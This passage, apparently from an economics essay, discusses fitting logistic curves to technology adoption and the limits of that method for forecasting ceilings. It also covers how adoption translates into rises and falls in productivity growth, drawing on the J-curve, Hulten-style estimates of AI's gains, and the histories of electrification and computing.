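Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, used the same curve and noise without that starting assumption. He took 16 readings at random times between −5 and −2 and planned to repeat the fit a thousand times, but the software stopped with an error because it could not find a best fit. It failed again with readings up to the midpoint. With readings up to time 2, when the curve has reached 88% of its ceiling, the estimates ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. With readings up to time 3, at 95% of the ceiling, they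 ranged from 0.90 to 1.18. These are the extremes of a thousand fits, so a typical estimate was better, but by time 2 most of the growth to be forecast is over.

Refitting a curve as each new noisy reading arrives can still give the wrong ceiling after 40 readings, when the curve is in its nearly straight middle section. The estimate settles only once the readings begin to level off. A good fit does not rule out this error. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* fitted logistic curves to French COVID-19 cases in March 2020 over many different spans of days. R² was above 0.99 every time, but dropping the most recent days changed the extrapolation more than dropping the earliest ones did.

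The best-known rule for how much data is enough comes from *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), a study by Modis and Alain Debecker. They made some 35,000 fits to simulated data and tabulated the error in each parameter against the noise in the data and the length of the history. If the observations cover at least half of the curve and each is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true value, with 90% confidence. When Modis restated the rule in 2007, he gave the confidence as 95%, which halves the expected number of forecasts that miss by more than 20%.

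Both versions assume that the process is logistic and that the forecaster knows how large the errors are. They also assume that the forecaster can tell when half the curve is in view, which is the hard part because it requires knowing the ceiling. Modis later worded the condition as half of the *fitted* curve, but if early fits tend to place the ceiling at twice the current level, they will tend to show half the curve in view whatever the true ceiling is. A technology at 5% of its real ceiling could then appear to satisfy the rule. The rule is safe only for someone who has another reason to believe that the midpoint has passed.

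Such confirmation comes late. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* reconstructed the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto from daily figures and found that its method could detect the three turning points only 5, 7 and 10 days after they happened. Surveys of technology adoption are often yearly, so a delay of even two or three observations would mean years.

### A ceiling known from outside

If the ceiling is known, the equation behind the straight-line method turns the current level and the steepness into a midpoint:

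t0 = t + ln(L/y − 1)/k

For the first technology in the table, 7.6 million users in year 5 and a ceiling of 100 million put the midpoint in year 10. When growth is fast, a mistake about the ceiling moves the estimated midpoint fairly little. Someone who wrongly believed that the ceiling was 200 million would put the midpoint about a year and a half too late. With a steepness of 0.1, the same mistake would put it more than seven years too late. Doubling the ceiling also doubles the fastest yearly rise at any steepness, so fast growth does not reduce the error in the size of the boom.

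Natural limits are often only upper bounds. A disease can infect at most the whole population, but it usually stops earlier. Sandberg and colleagues give the textbook formula for a population that mixes evenly, in which the outbreak stops growing once a fraction 1 − 1/R0 has caught the disease, where R0 is the number of people each case infects at the start. That is half the population if R0 is 2 and two-thirds if it is 3, but nobody knows R0 well in the first weeks of a new disease. Adoption of a technology can also level off below 100% of households or firms, as Griliches found with hybrid corn in the South.

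According to a rule from early work on COVID-19, forecasts become reliable once a curve has passed a third of its ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues would trust this rule only where the ceiling comes from independent evidence, because the ceilings estimated in that work were far too low.

Even a correct ceiling fixes only where the curve ends, not how fast it gets there. Sandberg and colleagues drew several curves that shared a ceiling and were identical up to the midpoint, but approached the ceiling at very different speeds because their brakes differed in the second half. If the brake is symmetric, the second half of the curve is the first half rotated 180 degrees, and the forecast is good once the midpoint has passed. Whether the brake is symmetric also has to be established from outside the data.

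### A known mechanism

Knowing why a technology spreads can supply some of the missing information, but its value depends on which parameter it helps determine. Outside knowledge of the steepness, k, is useful when the series is short and noisy, as in the simulation with five readings. It adds little when the series is long and clean, because k can already be estimated from the data. A reader of Cook's post tried the same experiment with 10,000 readings from the left tail and placed the steepness between 0.91 and 1.01, close to its true value of 1, but the ceiling and midpoint remained poorly determined. When the reader fixed the steepness and ceiling at their true values, the same tail was enough to find the midpoint.

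Sometimes the mechanism behind the growth gives the midpoint directly. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* studied the Zika outbreaks of 2015 and 2016 in Brazil. Mosquitoes spread Zika, and their numbers fall to a low level from May each year, so the turning point probably had to come before then. Estimates of the final size based on case counts alone did not become stable until slightly after the turning point. When the researchers fixed the turning point in advance, the estimate became stable sooner, and it was more accurate the closer the assumed date was to the real one. Few technologies have a seasonal limit like this, but a legal deadline, such as the date on which a country switches off analogue television, might serve the same purpose.

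Even perfect knowledge of how something spreads would not remove chance from a forecast of its final size. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* assumed such knowledge and calculated how much the size of an outbreak would still vary. The standard deviation of the final size was larger than its average unless people stopped being infectious at a rate at least about 2.4 times the rate at which they infected others. This result applies to small outbreaks that are already dying out, where a few chance infections matter a great deal. Chance should matter less for a product with millions of independent buyers, but it may still be a problem for forecasters when a few large firms make most of the early purchases.

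### Earlier technologies and other countries

For most technologies, the remaining source of information is what happened to other technologies. Bayesian methods give a formal way to use that history. The forecaster starts with a prior, the probability they assign to each possible ceiling before any data arrive, and updates it as observations come in.

Suppose that earlier household products levelled off at 25, 50 or 100% of homes, equally often, and that a new product starts out with the growth shown in the first column of the table. By year 5 the three ceilings imply ownership of 6.2, 7.1 and 7.6%. If a survey with a typical error of one percentage point then finds 7.6%, the chance that the ceiling is 25% falls from a third to about 17%, and the chance that it is 100% rises from a third to about 45%. The forecast still depends mainly on the three ceilings the forecaster chose at the start.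 By year 8 the same ceilings imply 15, 21 and 27%, and one more survey would nearly settle which is right. In practice the task is harder, because this calculation assumes that the forecaster knows k and the starting level exactly.

So the choice of earlier products matters a lot, and it is hard to choose well. Vartanova, Selling and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history*, review the usual complaints. Forecasters have no clear criteria for choosing a similar product. Records of failed products are scarce, so the comparison leans towards successes. And a really new technology has nothing comparable, although that is when a forecast would be most useful. Asking people whether they intend to buy does not solve the problem either, because more people say they will than do.

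Vartanova and colleagues tried to forecast ownership without relying on similar products. They collected ratings of 65 consumer technologies for qualities such as usefulness and ease of use, and predicted how many Americans owned each one from its age, its ratings and the pattern among the other 64. With ratings from survey respondents, the average error was 12.0 percentage points, compared with 14.4 for a forecast based on age alone. With ratings from two large language models, it was about 7, but those ratings may have drawn on information about which products became popular. The ratings predicted the change in ownership between 2022 and 2025 no better than an assumption of no change. This approach might narrow the range of plausible ceilings, but it does not yet show when a product will reach its ceiling.

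Other countries can be a better guide than other products because the technology is the same and only the starting date and setting differ. One model in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, by Gatignon and colleagues, estimates a separate ceiling for each country and relates the Bass parameters p and q to national characteristics.

In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic curves to each country's wind and solar power, discarding the erratic years before steady growth began. They cut the series short at different dates to see which results held up. The estimated ceiling, L, shifted a great deal, while the fastest yearly growth, kL/4, changed much less. The algebra would lead one to expect this, because the curve is nearly straight around the midpoint, so its slope can be measured there, but many combinations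 of k and L give the same slope.

They therefore built their forecast on growth rates. They simulated 13,000 worlds of 150 countries each and trained a machine-learning model on them to predict global growth from the early record of the leading countries. Then they gave it the real national figures. The table compares forecasts of the share of the world's electricity in 2023, all made with data up to 2015.

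| | Onshore wind (%) | Solar (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 7 | 5.3 |
| Jakhmola and colleagues, middle estimate | 7.8 | 4.8 |
| Exponential fitted to global data | 13 | 12 |
| Logistic fitted to global data | 5 | 1.5 |

Within eight years, the logistic fit to solar was too low by a factor of more than three, a clear case of low-ceiling bias. Forecasts based on national histories were much more accurate. The comparison slightly overstates their advantage, because Jakhmola and colleagues chose among versions of their model partly by how well each one reproduced the past. The method also needs some countries to be well ahead of the rest, so it would not work for a technology that reaches every country at about the same time.

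National data show that early fits can set the ceiling too high as well as too low. Fits to the first, accelerating years can set it too high because they miss the coming midpoint. Fits that include a first slowdown can set it too low because in many countries growth picked up again after a change of policy. In China, Greece and Australia, for example, the later pulse was faster than the first, so dating the midpoint by the first slowdown would have been wrong.

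Borrowing data from other countries can also fail badly. In *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information*, Lee, Lei and Mallick (2020) pooled data from many countries and estimated that the United States would have about 1.76 million cases in total, 99% of them by mid-July 2020. It later reported more than 100 million. Pooling helps only if countries further along the curve show what lies ahead, and early in the pandemic no country had yet had the later waves.

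### Reporting a range

A forecaster who cannot fix the ceiling can still give a range for it, and the dishwasher figures show how wide that range would be. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 50% of households, a steepness of 0.53 and a midpoint in year 5.75 comes within 1.7 points of all five observations. An exponential with no ceiling, starting at 4.3% and growing at a rate of 0.28, comes within 1.8 points. If the surveys have a typical error of two points, the data are compatible with every ceiling from 50% upwards, and the range stops at 100% only because ownership cannot go higher.

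Published ranges are usually much narrower. Modis complained that forecasters who quote an error of ±10% often don't mention that this is for a 68% confidence level, so the true value should fall outside the range about three times in ten. *On the Econometrics of the Bass Diffusion Model* (Boswijk and Franses, 2005) showed by simulation that two common ways of estimating the Bass model seriously overstate the precision of its parameters. The Toronto study, for example, used data up to 25 May 2003 to put the final number of cases in the second phase at 223, with a range of 200 to 247. Four days later the estimate was 271, and by 6 June it had settled at about 249, just outside the first range.

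The calculation behind such a range usually assumes the shape of the curve. It covers noise in the observations but not the chance that growth slows differently from the way the formula describes, so the range is too narrow when the data are too early to show how growth will slow. A better test is to make many forecasts from old data and count how often the true value falls inside the range. Jakhmola and colleagues did this and found that their ranges contained the true value about as often as they should. The ranges are wide, however. For solar power's share of the world's electricity in 2050, their middle estimate is 21%, and the 5th to 95th percentile range is 10% to 47%. They add that a model built on past trends cannot allow for sudden breaks, such as a geopolitical upheaval, so even that range leaves out some of the uncertainty.

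## How an adoption curve becomes a rise and fall in productivity growth

A forecaster with a reasonable range for adoption still has to convert it into growth in output per hour. The conversion takes a few lines of algebra, but the result depends on which quantity follows an S-curve.

### Which quantity follows the curve

If output per hour itself followed a logistic curve that started near zero, its percentage growth rate, k·(1 − y/L), would only ever fall. Such a curve cannot reproduce the rise in US productivity growth in the 1990s.

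It makes more sense to start from an economy that was already growing when the technology arrived. Let g be the growth rate it would have had anyway, and let F be adoption as a fraction of its ceiling, so that F runs from 0 to 1. Let G be the technology's total effect on the logarithm of output per hour once adoption is complete. (A rise of 0.01 in the logarithm is a rise of about 1%.) Then

ln(output per hour) = constant + g·t + G·F

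Growth is the yearly change in this logarithm. The constant drops out, the second term contributes g, and a logistic F rises by k·F·(1 − F) a year, so

growth = g + G·k·F·(1 − F)

The last term is the technology's contribution. It is close to zero when hardly anyone has adopted the technology, peaks at G·k/4 at the midpoint, and returns to zero as adoption finishes. Output per hour stays higher for good, but its growth rate goes back to g.

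The table shows this calculation for a technology with k = 0.4 and G = 0.15, which eventually raises output per hour by about 16%.

| Years from midpoint | Adoption (% of ceiling) | Contribution to growth (points a year) | Gain so far (points) | Gain still to come (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.3 | 14.7 |
| −5.5 | 10 | 0.54 | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| −2.5 | 27 | 1.18 | 4.0 | 11.0 |
| 0 | 50 | 1.50 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
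| 2.5 | 73 | 1.18 | 11.0 | 4.0 |
| 5.5 | 90 | 0.54 | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 98 | 0.11 | 14.7 | 0.3 |

If productivity growth would otherwise have been 1.5% a year, it is 2.04% both when adoption reaches 10% and eleven years later, when adoption reaches 90%. A forecaster therefore can't tell from the growth rate alone whether nine-tenths of the gain is still to come or only one-tenth.

The direction of change can show whether adoption is at 10% or 90%. At 10% the contribution is rising by about 0.17 points a year, and at 90% it is falling by the same amount. These changes are small compared with the quarterly swings in productivity growth that Musalem described. After three more years the contribution would be about 1.2 points if adoption had started at 10% and 0.2 points if it had started at 90%. This one-point gap is much easier to see, but the forecaster has to wait three years for it.

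Adoption figures would settle the question sooner if we knew the ceiling. When 20% of firms use the technology, F is 0.2 if every firm will eventually use it, but about 0.9 if only 22% ever will. So uncertainty about the ceiling makes the productivity forecast uncertain too.

The peak rate of productivity growth does not determine the total gain. A technology with G = 0.30 and k = 0.2 peaks at 1.5 percentage points a year, the same as one with G = 0.15 and k = 0.4, but its boom lasts twice as long and its total gain is twice as large.

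Estimates of k for AI vary widely. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) fitted a logistic curve to nine yearly figures from a McKinsey survey of firms' AI use and got a k of 0.25, with an R² of only 0.70 because the figures did not follow a clean S. With G still at 0.15, that k gives a peak of 0.9 points a year, and adoption takes nearly 18 years to climb from 10% to 90%. The paper treats 0.25 as a lower bound for AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks), and one of its settings for them is 0.85. With k at 0.85, the peak would be 3.2 points a year and the climb would take about five years.

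The hump in productivity growth need not be symmetric. If each adopter adds the same amount of output, rather than the same percentage, growth peaks earlier because the same addition is a smaller percentage of a larger total. A technology that doubled output per hour in this way would make its largest contribution to growth at 41% adoption.

### Where the total gain comes from

The value of G in the example was an assumption. Economists usually estimate G by adding up gains from individual tasks, using Hulten's theorem. Under the theorem, a small improvement in one part of an efficient economy raises total factor productivity by that part's share of GDP multiplied by its percentage cost saving. The share matters because a large saving on a task that accounts for little spending hardly changes the economy's total costs.

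Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies a version of the theorem to AI. *AI Economics* (2026) writes the calculation as a product of four factors:

TFP gain ≈ task scope × feasibility × labour share × gain per task

Task scope is the share of the wage bill that pays for tasks AI can do. Feasibility is the fraction of those tasks where AI is worth its cost, and the labour share is the part of the economy's income that goes to workers.

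Suppose that AI can do tasks that account for 40% of wages, that using it pays off in half of them, that labour receives 60% of income, and that AI saves 25% of the labour cost of each task. The gain in TFP is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03, or 3%.

The hump formula uses the gain in output per hour, G, which is larger than the TFP gain. When TFP rises, investment becomes more profitable, and firms add machines and buildings. In the standard growth model, they do so until the ratio of capital to output returns to its old level. Output per hour has then risen by the TFP gain divided by the labour share, which here is 0.03/0.6 = 0.05. The labour share cancels out, so G is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25.

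To reach the 0.15 of the earlier example, AI would have to save 25% on tasks that account for 60% of wages, which is a large effect. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, an earlier version of Acemoglu's paper, puts the TFP gain from AI at no more than 0.66% over ten years, less than a quarter of even the 3% example. Readers can easily mistake such a total for a yearly rate, so Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about a draft that gave 0.71%, points out that this meant about 0.07% a year. Nobody could detect a hump this small in the productivity statistics, so the method would have no turning point to find.

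The theorem is exact only for small changes. Suppose AI cuts the cost of 30% of tasks by 90%. If the economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, total costs fall by 27%, which is the share of tasks multiplied by the saving. If firms can shift work towards the cheaper tasks, so that these keep their share of spending, total costs fall by half. With a saving of 25% per task, the two figures are 7.5% and 8.3%, so the choice of assumption hardly matters. Multiplying share by saving therefore works reasonably well for modest improvements, but poorly for a technology that makes some tasks almost free.

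The calculation also leaves out faster invention. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a forum post, argues that this is the most important omission, because wider use of deep learning in research could by itself double the rate of productivity growth. The growth rate, not the level of productivity, would then follow the S-curve:

growth = g + h·F

where h is the extra growth once adoption is complete. With this formula the hump never comes down. That is a much stronger claim than a one-off saving on existing tasks, since it requires invention to go on at the faster pace after every laboratory has adopted the tools.

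### Why gains can lag behind use

The hump formula assumes that each adopter gets the full gain at once and that all adopters gain equally, and neither is likely. Most surveys count a firm as an adopter whether it uses a technology in one part of the business or throughout. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, used a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 factories and found that 22.8% used some AI in 2021. Adoption was far lower when they weighted it by how intensively each factory used AI. If productivity depends on depth of use, a forecaster who puts the unweighted figure into the formula will place the economy too far along the curve.

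Deep use takes time because firms have to change the work around the tool. A lawyer who drafts contracts twice as fast does not close deals twice as fast if the client still takes a week to reply. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, aleximas adds that tasks done without AI may take longer if nobody has redesigned the workflow to fit the models' output.

Experience with computers suggests that the redesign costs more than the machines. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*, reports Goldman Sachs economist Elsie Peng's study of computing and communications equipment across industries. Each dollar spent on hardware needed at least another $1.70 for software, data systems and reorganisation. The industries that gained most were those that put the most into redesigning work, not the earliest adopters or the biggest buyers of hardware.

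Early adopters could plausibly gain more or less than late ones. Firms with the most to gain have the strongest reason to adopt first, as Griliches found with farmers and hybrid corn. But early adopters also buy immature tools and make mistakes that later ones can avoid. The next table shows how much this matters, again with G = 0.15 and k = 0.4. In the column where early adopters gain more, the gain falls steadily from twice the average for the first adopter to nothing for the last. The next column reverses this. The final column gives everyone the same gain, five years after adoption.

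| Adoption (% of ceiling) | Equal gains | Early adopters gain more | Late adopters gain more | Equal gains, five years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 33 | 1.33 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.63 |
| 67 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 1.78 | 1.01 |
| 90 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 1.49 |

*(Contribution to growth, in percentage points a year)*

The boom in productivity growth peaks at a third of full adoption when early adopters gain more, and at two-thirds when late adopters gain more. With a five-year delay, growth is near its peak when adoption is at 90%, although someone looking only at the adoption figures would conclude that the boom was nearly over. The adoption curve and the total gain are the same in every case, so even perfect adoption data would not be enough to date the peak in productivity growth.

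### The productivity J-curve

Measured productivity may even fall before it rises. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, attribute this to investment that the statistics do not count. When a firm buys a machine, national accountants record the machine as output in the year it is built and as capital in the years the firm uses it. When the firm retrains its staff or redesigns its procedures, it also creates an asset that will bring returns for years, which economists call intangible capital, but hardly any of it appears in the accounts.

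In a 2018 draft of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a company that decides to teach its customers to order online. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it has 100 employees who produce 100 units a year. For two years, ten of them build the ordering system and output drops to 90 units a year. The finished system then lets the 100 employees produce 105 units a year for five years, until it is obsolete and output goes back to 100.

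Measured productivity falls by 10%, rises by almost 17%, and then falls back to its starting level. Both the initial fall and the rise are measurement errors. The company has only made an ordinary investment, giving up 20 units and getting back 25 over the following years, a return of between 6 and 7% a year. If it had bought a machine with the same cost and return, the accounts would have recorded both the investment and the capital, and measured TFP would have barely changed.

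For a whole economy, the error in TFP growth depends on two things that the accounts miss:

measured growth − true growth = (income share of hidden capital × growth of hidden capital) − (hidden investment as a share of output × growth of hidden investment)

Early on, hidden investment is growing fast and there is little hidden capital yet, so the effect of the missing investment is larger and the accounts understate productivity growth. Later, investment levels off while the accumulated capital keeps earning returns, which the accounts credit to productivity. Once hidden investment and hidden capital settle into steady growth, the error in the growth rate disappears.

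To combine the two halves of the argument, suppose that hidden capital builds up in step with a logistic adoption curve, is eventually worth 30% of a year's output, and earns 10% a year. Firms then devote 0.3·k·F·(1 − F) of output to building it, which the accounts leave out, while existing hidden capital earns 0.03·F, which the accounts count as productivity. Spending on upkeep adds the same amount to both, so it cancels. The table uses k = 0.4 as before, but now treats 0.15 as the technology's total gain in TFP.

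| Adoption (% of ceiling) | True contribution to TFP growth (points a year) | Error in the measured level of TFP (%) | Measured contribution (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | −0.8 | 0.30 |
| 25 | 1.13 | −1.5 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 1.50 | −1.5 | 1.80 |
| 75 | 1.13 | 0.0 | 1.80 |
| 90 | 0.54 | +1.6 | 0.99 |

The third column shows the J, dipping and then rising above zero. It shifts the hump in growth to the right. Measured growth understates true growth until adoption passes about 38%, and overstates it after that. It peaks at just under 2 points a year when adoption is a little over 60%, by which time true growth is already slowing. The measured contribution at 90% adoption is more than three times the contribution at 10%, so the two positions no longer look alike. But a forecaster would have to know the size of the hidden investment to use this difference.

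### How large the hidden investment is

Since nobody records this investment directly, Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred it from the stock market. If investors value a firm at more than its recorded assets would cost to replace, the difference may be the value of assets missing from its accounts. The researchers tested this on R&D in the 2018 draft, using data on listed US companies from 1961 to 2017. Each dollar of ordinary assets was associated with about $1.00 of market value, as expected, while each dollar of accumulated R&D was associated with $1.85 to $2.98, depending on the version of the regression.

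They then applied the method to computers. The 2021 paper estimates that, after adjusting for the intangibles that go with hardware and software, the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. The 2018 draft attributes more of the effect to software than to hardware. The correction is very large and depends on share prices being a good measure of hidden capital. Investors also pay for monopoly profits, and they are sometimes too optimistic, so a stock-market bubble would look like a surge in intangible investment.

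For AI, the 2018 draft gives a rougher calculation. US GDP growth had slowed from 2.72% a year in 2000–2007 to 2.17% in 2010–2017, a loss of about $107 billion a year at the 2017 size of the economy. Companies' recorded investment in AI was $26–39 billion in 2016. For AI alone to explain the lost output in 2017, firms would have had to invest a hidden $2.70 to $4.10 for each recorded dollar. The draft calls this "not implausible", because an earlier study had found up to $11.80 of market value for each dollar of computer capital. It adds that recorded AI investment was much smaller before 2017, so AI probably explains little of the slowdown in the earlier years.

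### Real losses as well as hidden investment

Some of the dip may be real. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, compared US factories in 2017 and 2021, again with Census data, and found that those using industrial AI became less productive before they recovered. They attribute the fall to adjustment costs, "not just mismeasurement", because they could see the disruption directly in factories that held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers.

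Early adopters later grew faster on average, but only if they survived the initial losses. That condition matters for forecasts of the whole economy, because economy-wide totals also include the factories that did badly. According to the Census Bureau's summary of the study, the losses were unevenly spread, so an average for all adopters may describe few of them.

Large listed companies show a similar pattern in their profits. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, companies in the early stages of using AI were 1–3% less profitable than those not using it, while companies that had embedded it deeply were about 6% more profitable. Part of that gap could exist because companies that were already profitable can better afford a long reorganisation.

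A forecast depends on whether a dip comes from hidden investment or real disruption. With hidden investment, firms are building assets that will later raise measured output, whereas after a disruption growth recovers only if the new way of working turns out to be better than the old one.

### Whether the theory can be wrong

A theory that predicts low growth first and high growth later can fit almost any data. Under such a theory, low growth means that firms are still investing, high growth means that the investment is paying off, and middling growth means that the economy is near the turning point. In February 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI might have a J-curve and added "Maybe not" (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Brynjolfsson, looking at US data from the same period, thought that the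 payoff had begun.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' method implies that the hidden investment should leave traces. Someone who explains low growth by a J-curve has to show enough spending to account for the gap, which was the aim of the AI calculation. R&D spending has grown fairly steadily for decades, so it should cause little error in productivity growth today, which is why the 2018 draft uses it as a test case. The size of the dip also limits the size of the later rise, because both come from the same assets. A forecaster who thinks that firms have invested little in reorganisation cannot also predict a large later rise from it.

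These constraints are useful only if someone can measure the spending. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, looked for signs of heavy investment in the US accounts and found that capital input had grown more slowly through 2025 than in 2013–2019. It considers this hard to reconcile with a technology boom unless the statistics badly mismeasure intangible capital. Such mismeasurement is part of the J-curve theory, so the finding cannot settle whether a boom is under way without a separate estimate of intangible capital.

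Estimates of AI-related intangible spending are far apart. A survey by the Atlanta Fed implies about $280 billion in 2026, according to Lichtenberg. Semafor's *AI spending likely higher than suggested, analysts say* reports that Goldman Sachs economists thought such spending was about as large as spending on data centres and other AI infrastructure, which would probably reach $700 billion this year. The two figures may not cover the same companies or countries, and both probably include some software that national accountants already record as investment.

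Even so, these figures give an upper limit on how much growth a J-curve could be hiding. The accounts miss growth only when hidden investment increases, so the growth missed in a year cannot exceed that year's hidden investment as a share of GDP. The survey figure is a little under 1% of US GDP. If firms had spent half as much the year before, the missing growth would be less than half a percentage point. If all of the Goldman figure were American and unrecorded, the limit would be a little over 2 points, enough to hide a boom as strong as that of the 1990s.

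Peng compared AI with the computer era and found that spending on AI hardware had risen faster than spending on computing equipment did at the same stage, but that spending on reorganising work seemed to be rising more slowly than it did in the 1990s. If that is right, AI's hidden investment is currently small relative to its hardware investment, and the J-curve explains less of any weakness in productivity than the size of the data-centre boom would suggest. Most of the reorganisation, and of the productivity dip that goes with it, could still lie ahead.

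## Electricity, computing and successive S-curves

Economists have better records of electricity and computing than of any other general-purpose technology. In both cases output per hour grew slowly for decades while the technology spread, then surged, then slowed again. With electricity, growth later picked up a second time, which a single adoption curve cannot explain.

### Electric motors in factories

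Thomas Edison's first power station opened in New York in 1882, but factories were slow to switch from steam. In 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Paul David used these figures in his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which is summarised in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Electricity's share of factory power rose to just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929 (David and Wright, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, 1999).

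A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, drawn through the electric power figures for the turn of the century and 1919, has a steepness of about 0.15 per year and a midpoint around 1918. It predicts 83% for 1929, which is near the observed figure, so the spread of electric power was close to logistic, as far as three observations can show. The curve also gives a rough estimate for 1909.

| Decade | Electricity's share of factory power, start to end (%) | Growth of manufacturing TFP (% a year) |
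|---|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | 5 to about 20 (from the curve) | under 1 |
| 1909–1919 | about 20 to just over 50 | under 1 |
| 1919–1929 | just over 50 to nearly 80 | over 5 |

*(The TFP figure for the first two decades is an average over about thirty years.)*

Electricity's share of factory power rose by about 30 points in both the 1910s and the 1920s, so productivity would have grown about as fast in each decade if every factory had gained as soon as it installed motors. Instead, nearly all the acceleration came after electrification passed its midpoint. The war does not explain this, because David and Wright left out the war years and still found that trend growth in manufacturing labour productivity rose from 1.5% a year in 1899–1914 to 5.1% in 1919–29.

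David argued that owners had to redesign their factories before they could benefit from electricity. According to History News Network's account of his article, a steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove every machine through belts running at the same speed, so owners stacked the work on several floors around it. Early electric factories kept much of this arrangement. In group drive, one motor turned a shaft that powered a group of machines, and firms often just added these motors to their existing equipment.

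The larger gains came with unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so they could occupy a single storey with lighter walls. Managers could arrange machines in the order of production, and a change in one department no longer stopped the whole plant. But owners had little reason to scrap old factories that still worked, so the new layout spread mainly when firms built new plants, as many did in the 1920s. Electricity had also become cheaper from about 1914–17, when large central stations overtook the generators in individual factories.

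Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries in the 1920s. The exception, transport equipment, had already done exceptionally well in the 1910s. David and Wright regard the decade's growth as yeast-like, using the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between growth that raises everything together, like yeast, and growth that comes up in scattered places, like mushrooms.

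They also warn against giving electricity all the credit. Mass immigration from Europe, which had brought in more than a million people a year, ended with the First World War and the laws of 1920 and 1924. Industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade before, and employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer.

A rough calculation supports the warning. Manufacturing TFP rose by 76% between 1919 and 1929, compared with perhaps 10% if it had kept growing at the old rate. If the whole difference had come from the rise of about 28 percentage points in electricity's share of factory power, full electrification would have multiplied factory TFP by about five, which is hard to believe. Part of the surge must have come from firms reorganising around motors they had bought earlier, and part from causes that had little to do with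 electricity.

### Computers and the surge of 1995 to 2004

The computer's spread also began with disappointing growth. In *Revisiting U.S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century* (2010), the economist Robert Gordon estimates that trend growth in output per hour across the whole US economy fell from 2.75% a year in early 1962 to 1.25% in late 1979. In business outside farming, growth dropped from 3.0% a year in 1960–73 to 1.1% in 1973–81, and recovered only to 1.7% in 1981–97.

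In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one "can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (cited in Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?*). Economists now call this puzzle the Solow paradox. Computers had only just become common at the time, according to Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2019). Measured at original purchase price, computers' share of business equipment doubled in ten years to about 5% in the late 1980s, then stayed near that level.

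That plateau would have misled anyone fitting S-curves at the time. A logistic curve fitted in 1990 to computers' share of equipment would have shown a nearly complete process, five years before the productivity surge began. The share had levelled off in dollars, but each dollar kept buying more computing power. Firms also took time to benefit from what they bought. Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found in 2003 that the gains from a firm's spending on information technology (IT) grew for about seven years.

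Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that US labour productivity grew 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016. Productivity growth also fell in 28 of the 29 other countries for which they had figures.

The surge had a narrower base than that of the 1920s. DeLong describes a near-consensus among economists that it had two sources. The industries that made computers and other IT equipment became much more efficient, and firms elsewhere bought far more computing power because it had become so cheap. In a 2000 article summarised in CFA Institute's *Does the New Economy Measure Up to the Great Inventions* (2001), Gordon also attributes much of the gain up to 1999 to technology investment and the manufacture of computers and other durable goods. Even after he allowed for the business cycle, growth was clearly faster than in 1972–95.

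A forecaster with perfect data on how many firms used computers could still have missed much of the surge, because part of it came from making computers. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, found that IT still contributed significantly to growth after 2004, but less than it had during the surge. In a later presentation, Sichel attributed 0.29 percentage points of the 1.56% annual growth in 2004–12 to TFP gains in IT production, and only 0.05 to TFP gains in other industries.

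### One big wave or several

By 2013, productivity growth in the computer era seemed to have started slowly, surged and then declined. Syverson (2013), in *Will History Repeat Itself?*, questioned whether the gains were over by comparing the era's productivity record with that of an earlier era, when electric motors and internal combustion engines spread. Brynjolfsson and colleagues later updated the comparison, setting labour productivity to 100 in 1915 for the earlier era and in 1995 for the later one, so that each year is compared with the one 80 years before it.

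| Phase | Electricity and combustion engines | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Slow growth | 1890–1915 | 1970–1995 |
| Surge | 1915–1924 | 1995–2004 |
| Slowdown | 1924–1932 | from 2005 |
| Second surge | 1933–1940, at 2.7% a year | none by 2016 |

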